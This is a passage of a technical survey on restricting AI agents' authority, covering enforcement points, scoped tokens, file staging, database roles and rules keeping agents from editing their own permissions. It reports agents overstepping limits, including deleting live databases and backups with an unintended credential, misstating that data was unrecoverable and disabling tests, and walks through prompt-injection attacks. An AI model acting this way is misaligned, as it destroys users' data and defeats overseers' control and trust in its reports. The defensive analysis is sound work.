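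In one attack, a routine that forged approvals replaced the Validator. The Executor carried out every unsafe task when there was no enforcement point and none when there was one, even though the Validator was compromised in both cases.

The enforcement point required a signed, single-use token for each task and also checked the action against a separate policy. In another test, the attacker had the signing key and could produce valid tokens, so the token check alone stopped no unsafe actions. The policy check alone stopped all of them. In the four-agent company, anyone who stole the broker's key could also issue any token they wanted. The email tool could limit the damage by keeping its own list of permitted recipients.

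The test shows that the enforcement point applied its policy correctly, but it is weaker evidence that someone could write a correct policy for a real company. The researchers derived the first policy from the labels they used to grade the results. They then wrote a second policy by hand without the labels. It classified all 60 tasks correctly, but they had also written the tasks.

A second attack hid a false approval in a document that the Researcher retrieved. This made the Validator more likely to reject tasks, so no unsafe action went through, even without the enforcement point. But the Validator also rejected 49 percent of the legitimate tasks. The enforcement point did not cause these rejections, since it acts only on tasks that the Validator has approved, and the Validator rejected 59 percent when the enforcement point was off. Adding an agent that removed false approvals before the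 Validator saw them cut the share of legitimate tasks rejected to 7 percent. With that agent, the Validator approved about 4 percent of the unsafe tasks, and the enforcement point stopped those.

### Permitted actions in harmful combinations

A check that looks at one action at a time may let an agent read a confidential file and then email it out. The design that Muruaga proposes in *Bounded Agents* therefore keeps a record of what all the agents working on a task have done so far. It describes authority as a scope

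S = (R, A, D, X)

where R is the set of permitted resources, A the permitted types of action, D the permitted classes of data, and X the pairs of actions that must not occur in the same session. When authority passes from one scope to another, the result is

S₁ ⊓ S₂ = (R₁ ∩ R₂, A₁ ∩ A₂, D₁ ∩ D₂, X₁ ∪ X₂)

A sub-agent has a permission only if both its own scope and its parent's scope include it, and it must follow the prohibitions in both, so it cannot have more authority than its parent. The design also sets budgets, such as a maximum number of irreversible actions, and compares each action with a statement of the task's purpose written before the session starts.

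At each hand-over, the formula combines the sender's scope with the receiver's role. In the four-agent company, authority to send email could not pass through Analyst, because Analyst's role does not include email. The company would need an orchestrator whose role covers both reading records and sending email, and which delegates reading to Analyst and sending to Operator. The company would also have to declare in advance that this task needs both actions, because X is meant to prohibit such pairs.

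Muruaga tested the design on two public collections of attacks, InjecAgent and AgentDojo, and assumed that the model had already obeyed the attacker.

| Attack | Success without the design | Success with it |
|---|---|---|
| Stealing data (InjecAgent) | 100% | 0% |
| The same, with one prohibited pair missing | 100% | 39.9% |
| Direct harm through a single action (InjecAgent) | 100% | 60.4% |
| Sending data or money out (AgentDojo) | 75% to 100% | 0% |
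| Destroying data (AgentDojo) | 38.6% | 4.0% |
| Manipulating records such as calendars (AgentDojo) | 90.5% | 12.1% |

With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the agent, the protection reduced the share of AgentDojo tasks completed by 13.9 percentage points when the system refused every action that needed approval, and by 8.6 points when a simulated person could approve them. Banking tasks had the largest drop under the stricter setting, from 68.8 to 50 percent. The design also doesn't track actions across sessions, so an attacker can get past the prohibited pairs by having one session read a file and another send it.

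*Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* describes SEAgent, a system that checks the path that led to an action. Its developers label each tool, agent and database, for example by whether its content is trustworthy and how sensitive its actions are. One rule blocks an untrusted agent from triggering any tool above low sensitivity, even if its request passes through trusted agents. In the demonstration, a third-party web search agent asked a smart-lock agent to unlock a door. The lock agent was trusted and had permission, so a check on only the previous agent in the chain would have allowed the request. SEAgent traced the request back to the search agent and blocked it.

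No attack succeeded against SEAgent on InjecAgent or AgentDojo, while 39 percent of the AgentDojo attacks succeeded against an unprotected agent. But both collections test single agents, and the evidence for teams of agents consists of case studies such as the one with the lock.

SEAgent's effect on how well agents do their tasks is also hard to judge. In one test of ordinary single-agent tasks, correctness fell from 72.97 percent without SEAgent to 68.29 percent with it. On tasks that needed two tools, it fell from 74.39 to 50 percent, but it rose on shorter and longer tasks, sometimes slightly and sometimes considerably, so some of the variation may be chance. SEAgent's separate memory component was on in that test and may have caused part of the loss. Teams of agents did somewhat better with SEAgent than without it, but the researchers had switched off the security rules for that comparison,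 so it does not show how the rules affect a team's performance.

Such rules can block legitimate work. In one test error, SEAgent wrongly stopped an agent from recording health data or registering an appointment because the agent had first looked something up on Wikipedia, which counted as an untrusted source. Relabelling Wikipedia as trusted would fix that case, but the four-agent company can't do the same with its incoming mail. If Reader's mailbox is untrusted and sending email counts as sensitive, the rule would block every reply to a customer.

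### Misuse within a narrow scope

The main objection to all these designs is that an agent can do harm without exceeding its authority. Operator's token lets it send one email to customer 4471, but a misled Operator could send the wrong file or an insulting message. In Muruaga's tests, most direct-harm attacks still succeeded because each needed only one permitted action. In AgentDojo, 18 attacks got past the checks, and 14 of them used the same type of action as the user's task. For instance, a rule that lets an agent add a calendar entry for its user also lets it add one for an attacker.

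Exact scopes are also hard to write. The clerk's request on the phone was easy to turn into a token because it named one customer, one set of records and one email. But a manager might ask the agents to sort out the week's complaints. Nobody knows beforehand which records the agents will need to read, whom they will need to contact or whether anyone is owed a refund. A scope wide enough for every possibility would come close to the manager's full permissions, while a narrow one would stop the agents halfway. The person writing the scope can also leave something out, such as the prohibited pair that was missing in Muruaga's tests.

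Narrowing a token's permissions limits the damage from misuse even when it does not prevent it. An agent that misuses a token for one customer's orders can harm that customer, whereas one with the clerk's full credential can harm all of them. This is a good reason to use narrow tokens, but narrowing helps little when a single permitted action, such as a large payment, can do serious harm.

For such actions, the scope has to cover the details as well as the type of action. Dantuluri and Sundi describe two systems that attempt this. AC4A divides access to a service into smaller permissions, since agents now tend to get all of it or none. PAuth derives the authority from the user's own request and lets the receiving service check where a value came from. If the user asked to pay the amount on a particular invoice, the service could reject an amount that came from somewhere else. In the phone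 example, specifying the attachment as well as the recipient would stop Operator from sending the wrong file, though someone would still have to check that Analyst had prepared the right one.

A company can also start with a narrow scope and widen it when necessary. Progent, a system that applies a written policy to each of an agent's tool calls, narrows the policy automatically but requires the user's approval to widen it. In the complaints example, each complaint could get its own token covering only the records of the customer who sent it. An agent would have to ask the manager before issuing a refund. This keeps most scopes exact, but the manager has to answer the requests, and a manager who approves them without reading them provides no protection.

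Software can write some of the policies. According to Muruaga, when a model wrote Progent's policies, attacks succeeded 1 percent of the time on AgentDojo and 3.9 percent on another benchmark, while none succeeded when people wrote them. Muruaga's own rules took moderate effort to write, with three to nine prohibited pairs for each area of work, and a company can reuse them for every task in that area. These figures come from benchmarks with known tools and tasks. They suggest that exact scopes are practical for routine work, such as sending customers their orders, but there is much less evidence that they are practical for open-ended work.

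An exact scope is of little use if the enforcement point cannot determine which actions fall within it. In Dantuluri and Sundi's simulation, every action came labelled with a tool and a resource, but they note that a real system must translate each tool call into that form. That is simple for an email with one recipient, but much harder if Analyst writes its own database queries and the tool runs them under an account that can read every customer's records.

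## Limiting access to files and databases

If Analyst's query tool logs in to the customer database as an administrator, the database will run any query Analyst writes, including one that deletes every customer record. If the tool's account is limited to what Analyst needs, the database will reject everything else. This is more reliable than having software inspect each query first, because a query's text doesn't always show everything the query will do. The same choice arises with files, because an agent on someone's computer can usually access everything that person can.

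### How small errors become large losses

The damage from an agent's mistake often depends more on what the agent's account can change than on how bad the mistake was. Zhong and colleagues describe an agent that tried to delete a file named with a single tilde. In many command lines, a tilde also stands for the user's home directory, and the agent deleted that instead. If the agent could have written only to its project folder, the same command would probably have produced an error message.

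Shared storage can spread the damage to other agents. Suppose Builder tidies the shared folder and replaces the company's returns policy with placeholder text. Analyst then mistakes the placeholder for the policy and drafts replies based on it, which Operator sends to customers. The company can't take back those emails, even if it restores the file. It also can't count on Builder to report the mistake. In 68 percent of the reports that recorded the agent's reaction, the agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong.

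### The study of 290 reports

Zhong and colleagues studied 290 reports, dated from February 2024 to March 2026, that cover 13 harnesses. Most (205) are issues that users filed on GitHub, a site where developers share code. Confirmed harm is described in 158 reports and a demonstrated attack in 49. The other 83 describe weaknesses with no demonstrated effect, so the figures on impact exclude them.

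Of the 207 incidents and attacks, 44 percent involved writing to files, 39 percent deleting them and 17 percent leaking secrets such as passwords and keys. Forty-two percent reached beyond the agent's project, and these were split fairly evenly among system files, the user's other files and secrets.

Of the cases whose reports made clear whether the user could recover, 40 percent ended in permanent loss (23 percent total, 17 percent partial). Another 29 percent took substantial effort to repair, and 31 percent were easy to repair, often because version control software had kept an earlier copy. Most users noticed the harm at once. The 8 percent who never noticed were mainly victims of silent theft in cases that security researchers reported.

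The model contributed to the harm in 168 of the 290 reports, the harness in 218 and the user in 105, and many reports involved more than one of these. A better model would have prevented only some of this harm. In 28 reports, for instance, the harness removed the user's instructions from the agent's context when it shortened a long session, so even a better model could not have followed them.

### Why prompts, filters and sandboxes fell short

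| Safeguard | Reports | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Rules on the harness's own file tools | 77 | They don't cover commands that the agent runs through a shell, a program that accepts typed commands |
| Command filters | 52 | They check a command's text, not its effect |
| Sandboxes | 41 | They block legitimate work and leave the files inside exposed |
| Fixed access policies | 130 | They are too loose for some tasks and too strict for others |
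| Approval prompts | 105 | Users approve everything, or cannot tell what they are approving |

An approval prompt usually shows the user a command. A request to build a program looks routine and doesn't show that one of the program's components will read the user's private keys. In 31 reports, the prompts gave users too little information to make a sound decision. In 80, users had turned on automatic approval, which Zhong and colleagues attribute to fatigue, since a single session can produce hundreds of prompts.

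Filters compare each command with a list of patterns. Some harnesses come with more than 100 rules, but different commands can have the same effect, and the effect of a single command can vary with its inputs and environment. Adding rules closes particular gaps but doesn't solve this problem.

A sandbox restricts which files a command can use, however the command is worded, but its boundary seldom fits the task. In the reports, sandboxes blocked test suites and software builds, and the harness then offered to rerun the command without the sandbox. Repeated offers led users to turn the sandbox off. Even when it stayed on, the agent could still delete the project files inside it.

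Strict settings can also backfire when users turn them off. One user of the coding tool Cursor turned off its deletion protection so an agent could delete duplicate files. The agent later deleted 90 percent of the project.

### Staging, snapshots and progressive permission

Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a file system that moves these controls out of the harness. A file system is the part of an operating system that stores and retrieves files, so it can detect every read and write, whichever command caused it. YoloFS combines three mechanisms.

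Staging keeps an agent's changes apart from the real files. If the agent edits a file, YoloFS saves the edited version separately and shows it to the agent, leaving the original unchanged. At the end of the session, the user reviews the changes and either commits them to the real files or discards them. The agent cannot commit its own changes.

YoloFS takes a snapshot of the staged files, by default after every command. The agent receives a list of the files the command created, changed or deleted, and it can return to an earlier snapshot if something looks wrong. YoloFS keeps the undone changes so that the user can see what happened and the agent can restore them if undoing them was a mistake.

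Neither mechanism protects secrets, because reading a password can't be undone. Progressive permission can stop an access before it happens. Each file or folder has one of five settings: allow, deny, read-only, ask before any access, or ask before writing. A folder's setting covers everything inside it unless the user sets an exception. When an access needs the user's approval, YoloFS pauses the command and shows the user the file's location and the type of access. The user can answer for that access alone or set a rule for later ones. YoloFS accepts rule changes only from the user, so an agent can't widen its own access.

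The researchers tested YoloFS on 11 small projects in which a routine command did hidden damage. In one, a code formatter also deleted documentation. They also ran 112 routine tasks, each a single operation such as copying or deleting a file.

| Harness | 11 tasks with hidden damage | Routine tasks completed | Prompts per routine task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with YoloFS | Agent undid the damage in 8; 3 stayed staged for the user | 99% | 0.4 |
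| Claude Code | Damage in 10; asked the user in 1 | 98% | 0.9 |
| Codex | Asked the user in all 11 | 100% | 0.4 |
| Copilot | Damage in 10; asked the user in 1 | 96% | 1.3 |
| Gemini | Damage in 9; failed to run the command in 2 | 75% | 2.2 |

YoloFS and Codex prompted the user the same number of times, but Codex's prompts in the hidden-damage tasks showed only the command, so a user would have had little reason to refuse. With YoloFS, the agent could see the damage and reverse most of it without help. In the three tasks where the agent did not undo the damage, it looked like part of the job. In one, a deployment script copied the source code to a new folder and deleted the original, and the agent took this for normal behaviour.

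In those three tasks, the user has to notice the problem in the final review. That should be easy in projects of 10 to 41 lines, but much harder after a session that changed thousands of files. The 112 routine tasks show that YoloFS asks fewer questions than most harnesses without blocking ordinary work, but they don't test the user's judgement either, because the researchers' software approved every request.

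Staging also keeps an agent's uncommitted mistakes from reaching the rest of its team. If Builder's edits to the returns policy were staged, Analyst would keep reading the old policy until someone approved the new one. However, Analyst would also have to wait for correct updates. YoloFS leaves it to other software to reconcile conflicting edits from several agents. It covers only files, so it could not undo an email or a change to a remote database, but Zhong and colleagues suggest that the same principles could apply to other systems that store data.

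### The Replit deletion

In July 2025, an AI agent from the coding platform Replit deleted a live database during a freeze that was supposed to prevent any changes (Fortune, 2025). Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was using the agent to build an application. According to SaaStr, the database held 1,206 executive records and more than 1,196 company profiles, and the agent had received eleven warnings in capital letters not to make changes.

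The warnings did not change the agent's permissions. SaaStr considers the biggest problem to be that the application used one database for both development and live data, which SaaStr had never imagined it would do. As a result, an agent that was supposed to be experimenting had permission to delete real records.

The agent then told Lemkin that he could not restore the data, but he restored it himself. The Stack pointed out that Replit's introductory documentation already described a rollback that included database changes. Anyone who loses data this way should therefore check the recovery options without relying on the agent that caused the loss.

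Kumar and colleagues list the case in their Agent Incident Registry as real data loss, although the loss proved temporary. The registry contains 92 failures that involved no adversary, 87 of which caused real harm. People seldom publicise harmless mistakes, so this proportion doesn't measure how often agents' mistakes do damage.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced automatic separation of development and live databases, better rollback, and a mode in which users could plan with the agent without letting it change anything. According to Replit's documentation, the two databases have run on different infrastructure since December 2025. Separation is the most important of these changes because it works even if the agent ignores its instructions. SaaStr doubted that the planning mode would enforce a freeze. To enforce one, the platform would have to withdraw the agent's write permission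 until the freeze ended.

### The Supabase credential

Many databases can apply row-level rules, which determine the records each account may see. For instance, a customer who logs in to a shop's website might see only their own orders, even though the same table holds everyone's. In the same month as the Replit deletion, the security company General Analysis showed how an agent could get around such rules on Supabase, a database platform for developers.

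*Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database* (Willison, 2025) summarises an attack in which a coding agent becomes another confused deputy. A developer asks the agent to list the latest support tickets, one of which contains a prompt injection. The agent then reads a private table and copies its contents into the ticket, where the attacker can see them. It can do this because it uses the service_role credential, which bypasses every row-level access rule.

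Supabase's *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025) replies that the row-level rules "remain fully enforced", but concedes that the MCP server ran with higher privileges in this case. The database applied its rules correctly, but they exempted the server's account and so gave no protection against the agent. The fix is to connect the agent through an account that the rules cover. Supabase planned an MCP service that would build on customers' existing permissions and row-level rules.

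Supabase knew of no customer who had lost data this way. It had already tried adding warnings to query results and using a model to detect dangerous content. These measures reduced the risk but did not eliminate it.

A read-only setting would have helped more, because it would have stopped the agent from writing the stolen data into the ticket, which Willison notes was the attacker's way of getting data out. This works when the database is the only way out, but in the four-agent company, Operator could still send a record by email, or Reader could send it in a web request. Supabase considers prompt injection the main concern even in read-only mode.

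Its firmest advice is never to connect an agent directly to live data. Analyst can't follow this advice because its job is to answer questions about real customers, but Builder can develop software using made-up ones.

### Losses in 2026

A case from April 2026 shows that an agent can cause a large loss with a credential nobody meant it to use. PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage reservations and payments. Its founder, Jer Crane, wrote that a Cursor agent running Claude Opus 4.6 took nine seconds to delete the company's live database and all the backups stored at the same level.

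According to the hosting company, Railway (Abdelwahab, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*), nobody had told the agent to delete a database. The agent decided that a deletion would help fix an unrelated problem, found a Railway access token on the user's machine and used it. The token covered everything in the account, although Railway also offered tokens for a single project. Railway admits that its set-up process did not make the right choice obvious.

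Railway already gave people who deleted a storage volume through its website 48 hours to change their mind, but it deleted the volume immediately when a program sent the same request. The request also made the backups disappear from the website, though Railway later recovered all the data. Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to requests from programs and now also delays the deletion of backups.

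Railway's 48-hour delay on deleting volumes may not cover every kind of deletion. In *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, docrocket-mad asked Railway for help after a mistaken database command removed tables. The delay did not apply because the volume itself was still there. docrocket-mad was told that Railway could do nothing unless the customer had made or enabled backups.

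In early 2026, Alexey Grigorev, founder of the online course provider DataTalks.Club, was using Claude Code with Terraform, a tool that creates and removes whole sets of servers and databases. According to Fortune (2026), a small set-up mistake on a new laptop left the automation unable to distinguish real resources from those it could safely delete. It erased DataTalks.Club's live system, which held two and a half years of data. Tom's Hardware reported that the recovery snapshots were also deleted.

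In *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, Grigorev describes how he recovered the database. He had added to the risk by putting a second website on the same infrastructure against Claude's advice, because he did not think separate set-ups were worth the cost.

Similar losses have happened with ordinary files. On 4 November 2026, Claude deleted the syllabus and a year of lecture notes belonging to William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago who had asked it to renumber pages. Baude recovered them only because the storage service Dropbox kept earlier versions that Claude could not delete, according to *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes* (Cross, 2026).

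Cross also describes a September case in which Claude Code deleted about 48,000 project files in 103 seconds, despite instructions to change only a test copy. A Windows directory junction, a link that makes one folder appear inside another, had caused it to misidentify where the copy ended. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* treats the case as an allegation. If the account is accurate, the test copy contained a path to the real files and so was not separate from them.

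### A permission table for Analyst

Suppose the four-agent company has 100,000 customers and keeps 20 fields of information about each, or 2,000,000 values in all. Analyst answers questions about orders and needs only four fields to do so: the customer's number and name, the order history and the delivery status. The company starts with an administrator's credential and adds one restriction at a time, so each row of the table includes the restrictions above it.

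| Restriction | Setting for Analyst | Most it can destroy | Most it can disclose |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Administrator's credential | All 100,000 records and their backups | 2,000,000 values |
| Protected backups | Nightly copies under a separate account | Up to one day's changes | 2,000,000 values |
| Separate test and live systems | Tests use invented customers and another credential | Up to one day's changes; nothing real during tests | 2,000,000 values; nothing real during tests |
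| Read-only role | Can look up records but not change them | Nothing | 2,000,000 values |
| Chosen columns | 4 of the 20 fields | Nothing | 400,000 values |
| Row-level rule | Only the customer the task concerns | Nothing | 4 values per task |
| Query limit | At most 500 customers a day | Nothing | 2,000 values a day |

The figures hold only if each restriction works and Analyst has no other credential. The second condition can easily fail, as the PocketOS case shows, so the company should also keep administrators' tokens off the machine that Analyst runs on.

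**Backups.** Nightly backups limit the loss to changes made since the last backup. A company can reduce the loss further by saving the database's log of changes. Railway's documentation describes a service that archives this log in separate storage, so that a customer can restore the database to a moment between two backups.

Analyst must not have permission to delete backups. It also should not be able to restore them, because restoring an old backup on Railway removes all the newer ones. A backup is also a second copy of every customer's record, so the company has to prevent Analyst from reading it. Someone should also practise restoring the data, or the company may discover only after a loss that its backups don't work.

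**Test and live systems.** This restriction matters when the company tests a change to Analyst's model or instructions. If the test system has its own credential, a mistake like the one at Replit can affect only invented records. But if the company copies the live database into the test system, a test run could disclose real customers' details.

A database role is an account with a defined set of permissions. If the role is read-only, the database blocks deletions however the query is worded, whereas a filter on queries, like a filter on commands, can miss a deletion worded in an unexpected way. The company should also check stored procedures, which are small programs kept in the database. Some run with the permissions of whoever wrote them, so a read-only account that can start one may still be able to change data through it.

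A read-only role doesn't make backups unnecessary. Other programs and members of staff still write to the database, and they make mistakes too.

Analyst can be given access to only the database columns it needs. It does not need payment details, or the customer's email address if Operator's email tool looks that up. Leaving out columns also reduces the text that can mislead Analyst. If customers can type comments into their own records, leaving out the comments column keeps Analyst from reading a hostile one.

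The **row-level rule** makes the largest difference to what Analyst can disclose. When Analyst works on a question from customer 4471, the database adds a condition to every query that limits the results to that customer's record. If hostile text leads Analyst to request all 100,000 customer records, the database still returns only that one.

The harness has to supply the customer number from the task's token. If Analyst could set the number in its own query, a misled Analyst could request any customer's data. The rule must also apply to the account that Analyst uses, because the problem at Supabase was that the agent's account was exempt from such rules.

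**Query limit.** A row-level rule restricts what each task can read but not how many tasks run. If a stranger can get Reader to open a task for any customer number, Analyst could work through the whole database one customer at a time. With a limit of 500 customers a day, this would take 200 days, giving the company time to notice. The limit should count the customers whose records the database reads, not the lines of results, because one line can combine information about many people. A separate time limit would stop a badly written query from slowing down the database for other users.

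### Blocked work and approval fatigue

Each restriction can prevent legitimate work. Suppose a manager asks Analyst how many customers returned an item in March. The row-level rule blocks the query because it would have to read every customer's record. The company could lift the rule for managers' questions, but then Analyst could disclose 400,000 values again. A safer solution is to have ordinary software calculate common totals each night and let Analyst read only the results. Totals for very small groups can still identify people, so the software should leave those out.

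Other requests are harder to foresee, such as when a customer asks about a payment or wants the orders from two accounts. If a clerk must approve every query and the company receives 300 questions a day, the clerk gets at least 300 prompts and will probably stop reading them. If the permissions cover the usual questions and only 2 percent fall outside them, the clerk gets about six prompts. Supabase recommends keeping manual approval on, but it also warns users about fatigue and "always approve" settings.

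Strict limits on file access don't necessarily reduce the number of prompts. Gemini asked the most questions and completed the fewest routine tasks, and most of its failures occurred because its harness blocked access to files outside the project. It succeeded on 55 percent of tasks involving such files, compared with 97 percent for Claude Code. The two harnesses used different models, so their file access policies may not explain the whole difference.

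A permission prompt is also more useful if it describes the effect of a request. The clerk can judge "read the orders of customer 5120 while answering customer 4471" much more easily than the text of a database query. YoloFS takes this approach with files. It asks about a file or folder, so the answer applies whichever command the agent uses next.

However, rules that save the user from repeated questions can accumulate. YoloFS keeps a user's rules for later sessions in the same project, so a folder the user opened for one task may stay open for the next. In the four-agent company, an exception for customer 5120 should expire when the task ends. If clerks keep granting the same exception, the company can add it to Analyst's ordinary permissions after someone works out how much more Analyst could then disclose.

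## Preventing agents from changing the code and permissions that govern them

The company has to store the rules that limit its agents somewhere, including the exception that lets Analyst read customer 5120's orders. If an agent can write to that place, it can add to its own permissions, so the listed permissions no longer limit what it can do. Items that set an agent's authority are easy to overlook because they take many forms.

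| Authority-setting item | What it decides |
|---|---|
| Harness settings | Which tool calls run without a person's approval |
| Tool list | Which tools the agent can call, and with which credentials |
| Cloud and database roles | What a service will do for the agent's account |
| Deployment code | Which software goes into service, and on which machines |
| Scheduled jobs | What runs later, and under whose account |
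| Standing instructions and memory | How the agent uses the permissions it has |
| Saved skills | Which stored procedures and programs the agent reuses |

Standing instructions belong on the list even though they grant no permissions, because whoever writes an agent's instructions can direct how it uses all the permissions it has.

*Your Agent, Their Asset* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect on OpenClaw, a personal agent that updates its own memory, instructions and skills and loads them in every session. The researchers connected it to a real email account, a payment service in test mode and local files, then tested 12 kinds of harm with four models. Without tampering, the agent took the harmful action in 24.6 percent of attempts on average. After the researchers planted hostile content in its memory, instructions or skills, the average was 64 to 74 percent. Claude Opus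 4.6 resisted best, but its rate rose from 10 percent to between 33 and 55 percent.

### The pairwise rule

Let W(i) be everything that agent i can write to, and A(j) the set of items that determine agent j's authority. The rule is

W(i) ∩ A(j) = ∅ for every ordered pair of agents i and j, including i = j.

No agent may write to anything that helps decide what any agent is allowed to do. Checking this rule for n agents takes n² comparisons. Four agents need 16, of which 4 compare an agent with itself and 12 compare it with another agent.

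W(i) must include indirect changes. If a scheduled job copies files from the shared folder into the settings folder, Builder can change the settings. A(j) must include the record of who may edit agent j's settings, the record of who may edit that record, and so on, as in Saltzer and Schroeder's question about O'Hara.

Suppose the code repository holds Operator's deployment rules, which let it deploy only to the public web server and only after the software passes its tests. The shared folder holds Analyst's standing instructions. Staff install the harness by hand and keep its settings elsewhere.

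| Agent that writes | Reader's authority | Analyst's authority | Builder's authority | Operator's authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reader | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Analyst | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Builder | Pass | Fail: instructions in the shared folder | Pass | Fail: rules in the repository |
| Operator | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |

Reader and Analyst pass because they can only read. Reader would fail if a service on the company's own network accepted commands through web addresses, since fetching a page could then change a setting. Operator passes as long as it deploys only the company's products.

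Builder fails two checks. It could delete the requirement for tests or add another server to the list, and Operator would follow the new rules with its own credentials. A stranger's email might be enough to start this, because Reader sends messages to Builder. The company can fix both failures by moving the rules and the instructions to places where only staff can write. But if the company later lets Builder maintain the harness and Operator deploy it, both agents will fail all the checks in their rows, 8 of the 16 in total, because the harness applies the limits on all four agents.

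*Cross-Agent Privilege Escalation* (Willison, 2025) summarises a September 2025 finding by the security researcher Johann Rehberger that several coding agents on one computer could be tricked into changing one another's settings, which would widen their permissions. The original set-up passed all 4 self-checks, but protecting each product's own settings does not cover the other 12 checks.

Some products now cover part of that gap. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code cannot write to certain protected locations without a person's approval, unless the session allows it to skip permission prompts. These locations include its own settings and those of some code editors. A manufacturer can list only the products it knows about, so the company using the agents still has to compare each agent's write access with its own inventory.

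For 1,000 agents, the rule would require a million checks. A quicker method is to merge all the items that set agents' authority into one protected list and compare each agent with it once, which finds the same violations in 1,000 checks.

### Keeping agents out of protected items

One defence is to have the settings owned by a different operating-system account from the one that runs the agent's tools, so that the harness can read the settings but the tools can't change them. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) proposes that a running agent should be unable to write to the files that define its identity and core rules. Separate accounts don't protect the settings if the agent finds an administrator's credential, much as the agent at PocketOS found a token that nobody meant it to use.

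A read-only mount lets an agent read a folder from inside its sandbox but not write to it. This protection fails if the agent can reach the same files by another route. *A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants* (2026) found that some systems checked only the path named in a request, not the location it led to after following any links. The fix is to check the real location before every read, write, move or copy. The evaluation also found weak protection for login keys, start-up files and scheduled tasks, which determine who may log in and what runs later.

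With signed configuration, the harness loads only settings with a valid signature from a key that staff control. Even if an agent manages to change the settings, its changes have no effect. Old settings also have valid signatures, so the harness needs to check the version number too. Otherwise, an agent could bring back permissions that the company has since withdrawn. Signatures also don't help if an automatic service signs whatever Builder saves in the repository.

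*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes a stricter version that ties an agent's credentials to a digest of its instructions, model, tools and memory. Any change to these cancels the credentials until someone reauthorises the agent. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, point out that exact matching also rejects many harmless changes. For example, an agent that saved a note to memory after each task would have to be reauthorised every time.

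People can review changes before they take effect. *Knowledge Activation* (2026) describes a system in which every change to a shared skill must pass a review against 24 criteria. Human review is practical when there are few changes, but reviewers who receive hundreds will tire of them, just as users tire of approval prompts.

### A test of checks on file writes

An enforcement point that controls Builder's writes has to turn several warning signs into one decision. *Trust Is Not a Score* (Zabolotnii, 2026) compared ways of doing this on 174 invented file writes by a coding agent. Of these, 87 contained a fault, such as a path that led outside the permitted folder, a hidden password or a change that disabled tests. The rest were harmless writes matched to the faulty ones. Of the faulty writes, 63 should have been refused and 24 sent to a human for review.

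| Decision rule | Admitted, of 63 to refuse | Admitted, of 24 to review | Refused, of 87 harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every check must pass | 0 | 7, then 0 after a fix | 3, then 2 |
| Risk score, published example settings | 56 | 24 | 0 |
| Risk score, best settings | 0 | 7, then 0 after a fix | 3, then 2 |
| Path as written and format only | 38 | 24 | 0 |

The risk score adds up weighted warning signs and refuses a write when the total reaches a threshold. The example settings, from a vendor's documentation, use weights of 0.45, 0.30 and 0.25 and a threshold of 0.6. A write that triggers only one warning scores at most 0.45, so it is allowed however serious the fault. The strict rule refuses a write on any single warning. Zabolotnii proves that, for yes-or-no warnings that can each occur alone, the score matches this rule exactly when the threshold is no higher than the smallest weight.

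The strict rule's zeros overstate how well it works, because Zabolotnii wrote both the checks and the cases, and improved the checks after the first run. OpenAI's gpt-5.5 then wrote 124 new cases, knowing only the policy and a public description of the checks. The strict rule admitted 35 of the 79 faulty writes, and the best risk score admitted the same 35. Combining the checks differently cannot make up for a missing check. Some of the 35 were errors in the test set-up or faults that the checks were never meant to catch. Excluding those, 16 of 62 faulty writes (26 percent) got through.

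Half of those 16 writes disabled tests. In the four-agent company, Operator may deploy only software that passes its tests, so the tests are an authority-setting item too. Moving the deployment rules out of the repository doesn't solve the problem if Builder can still weaken the tests. Builder has to write some tests to do its job, so the company needs either other tests that Builder can't change or a person to review every change to the tests.

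An approval also has to apply to the exact version the reviewer saw. In 18 scripted sequences of events, a rule that kept old approvals and checks valid after the context or policy changed produced the correct decision in 13. The full design, which cancels them after such a change, was correct in all 18, although Zabolotnii also wrote the expected answers.

### Agents created at run time

The pairwise checks assume that the company knows its agents in advance, but many frameworks let one agent create others during a task. Cai, Zhang and Hei (2026), in *When Child Inherits*, model such a system as a tree. The main agent is the root, every other agent has one parent, and each agent has a role. Their rule for tools and other resources is

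Access(b) ⊆ τ(ρ(b))

where ρ(b) is the role of agent b and τ gives the resources that a role needs.

OpenClaw broke this rule. By default, it gave each new helper agent a copy of its parent's context and every tool except four session-management tools, regardless of the helper's task. In one demonstration, a helper assigned only to tell history jokes followed an unrelated file-reading rule inherited from its parent. In another, a helper shut down a second helper over which it had no authority. The weaknesses also appeared with models from five other vendors, so switching models would not fix them. Two other frameworks, Hermes and Agent Zero, passed on less context, but neither enforced limits on an agent's tools based on its role.

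Cai and colleagues propose a registry outside the models. When a parent creates a child, the registry records the child's permissions according to its role. Nobody can change the entry afterwards, and the parent can't grant anything it lacks. An enforcement point checks each of the child's actions against the entry. If P is an agent's set of permissions, then

P(child) ⊆ P(parent) ∩ τ(role of child).

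Suppose Builder creates a helper to write tests, which requires access to the repository and a test server. Builder has no permission for the server, so the helper gets access only to the repository. The same limit applies to any helper that this helper creates. However many descendants Builder has, none can gain a permission that Builder lacks, which avoids the undecidable cases that Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman found.

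Builder writes its helper's first instructions, which breaks the pairwise rule. This exception is fairly harmless because the helper can do nothing that Builder couldn't do itself. But if each helper gets its own allowance, Builder can exceed a limit on quantity by creating more helpers. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (2026) warns that giving every accepted copy of an agent a fresh grant multiplies budgets and voting weight in approvals. If Builder may make 20 changes a day and creates nine helpers with the same allowance, the ten agents can together make 200 a day. Helpers should therefore draw on their parent's allowance. *L3M* (2026) keeps authority, budgets and parentage in a single tree, which makes shared allowances easier to track.

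The evidence for the registry is a proof and worked examples, so its drawbacks in practice are unknown. One likely drawback is that a helper can't receive another permission when its task grows, so its parent has to replace it.

### The case for letting agents change themselves

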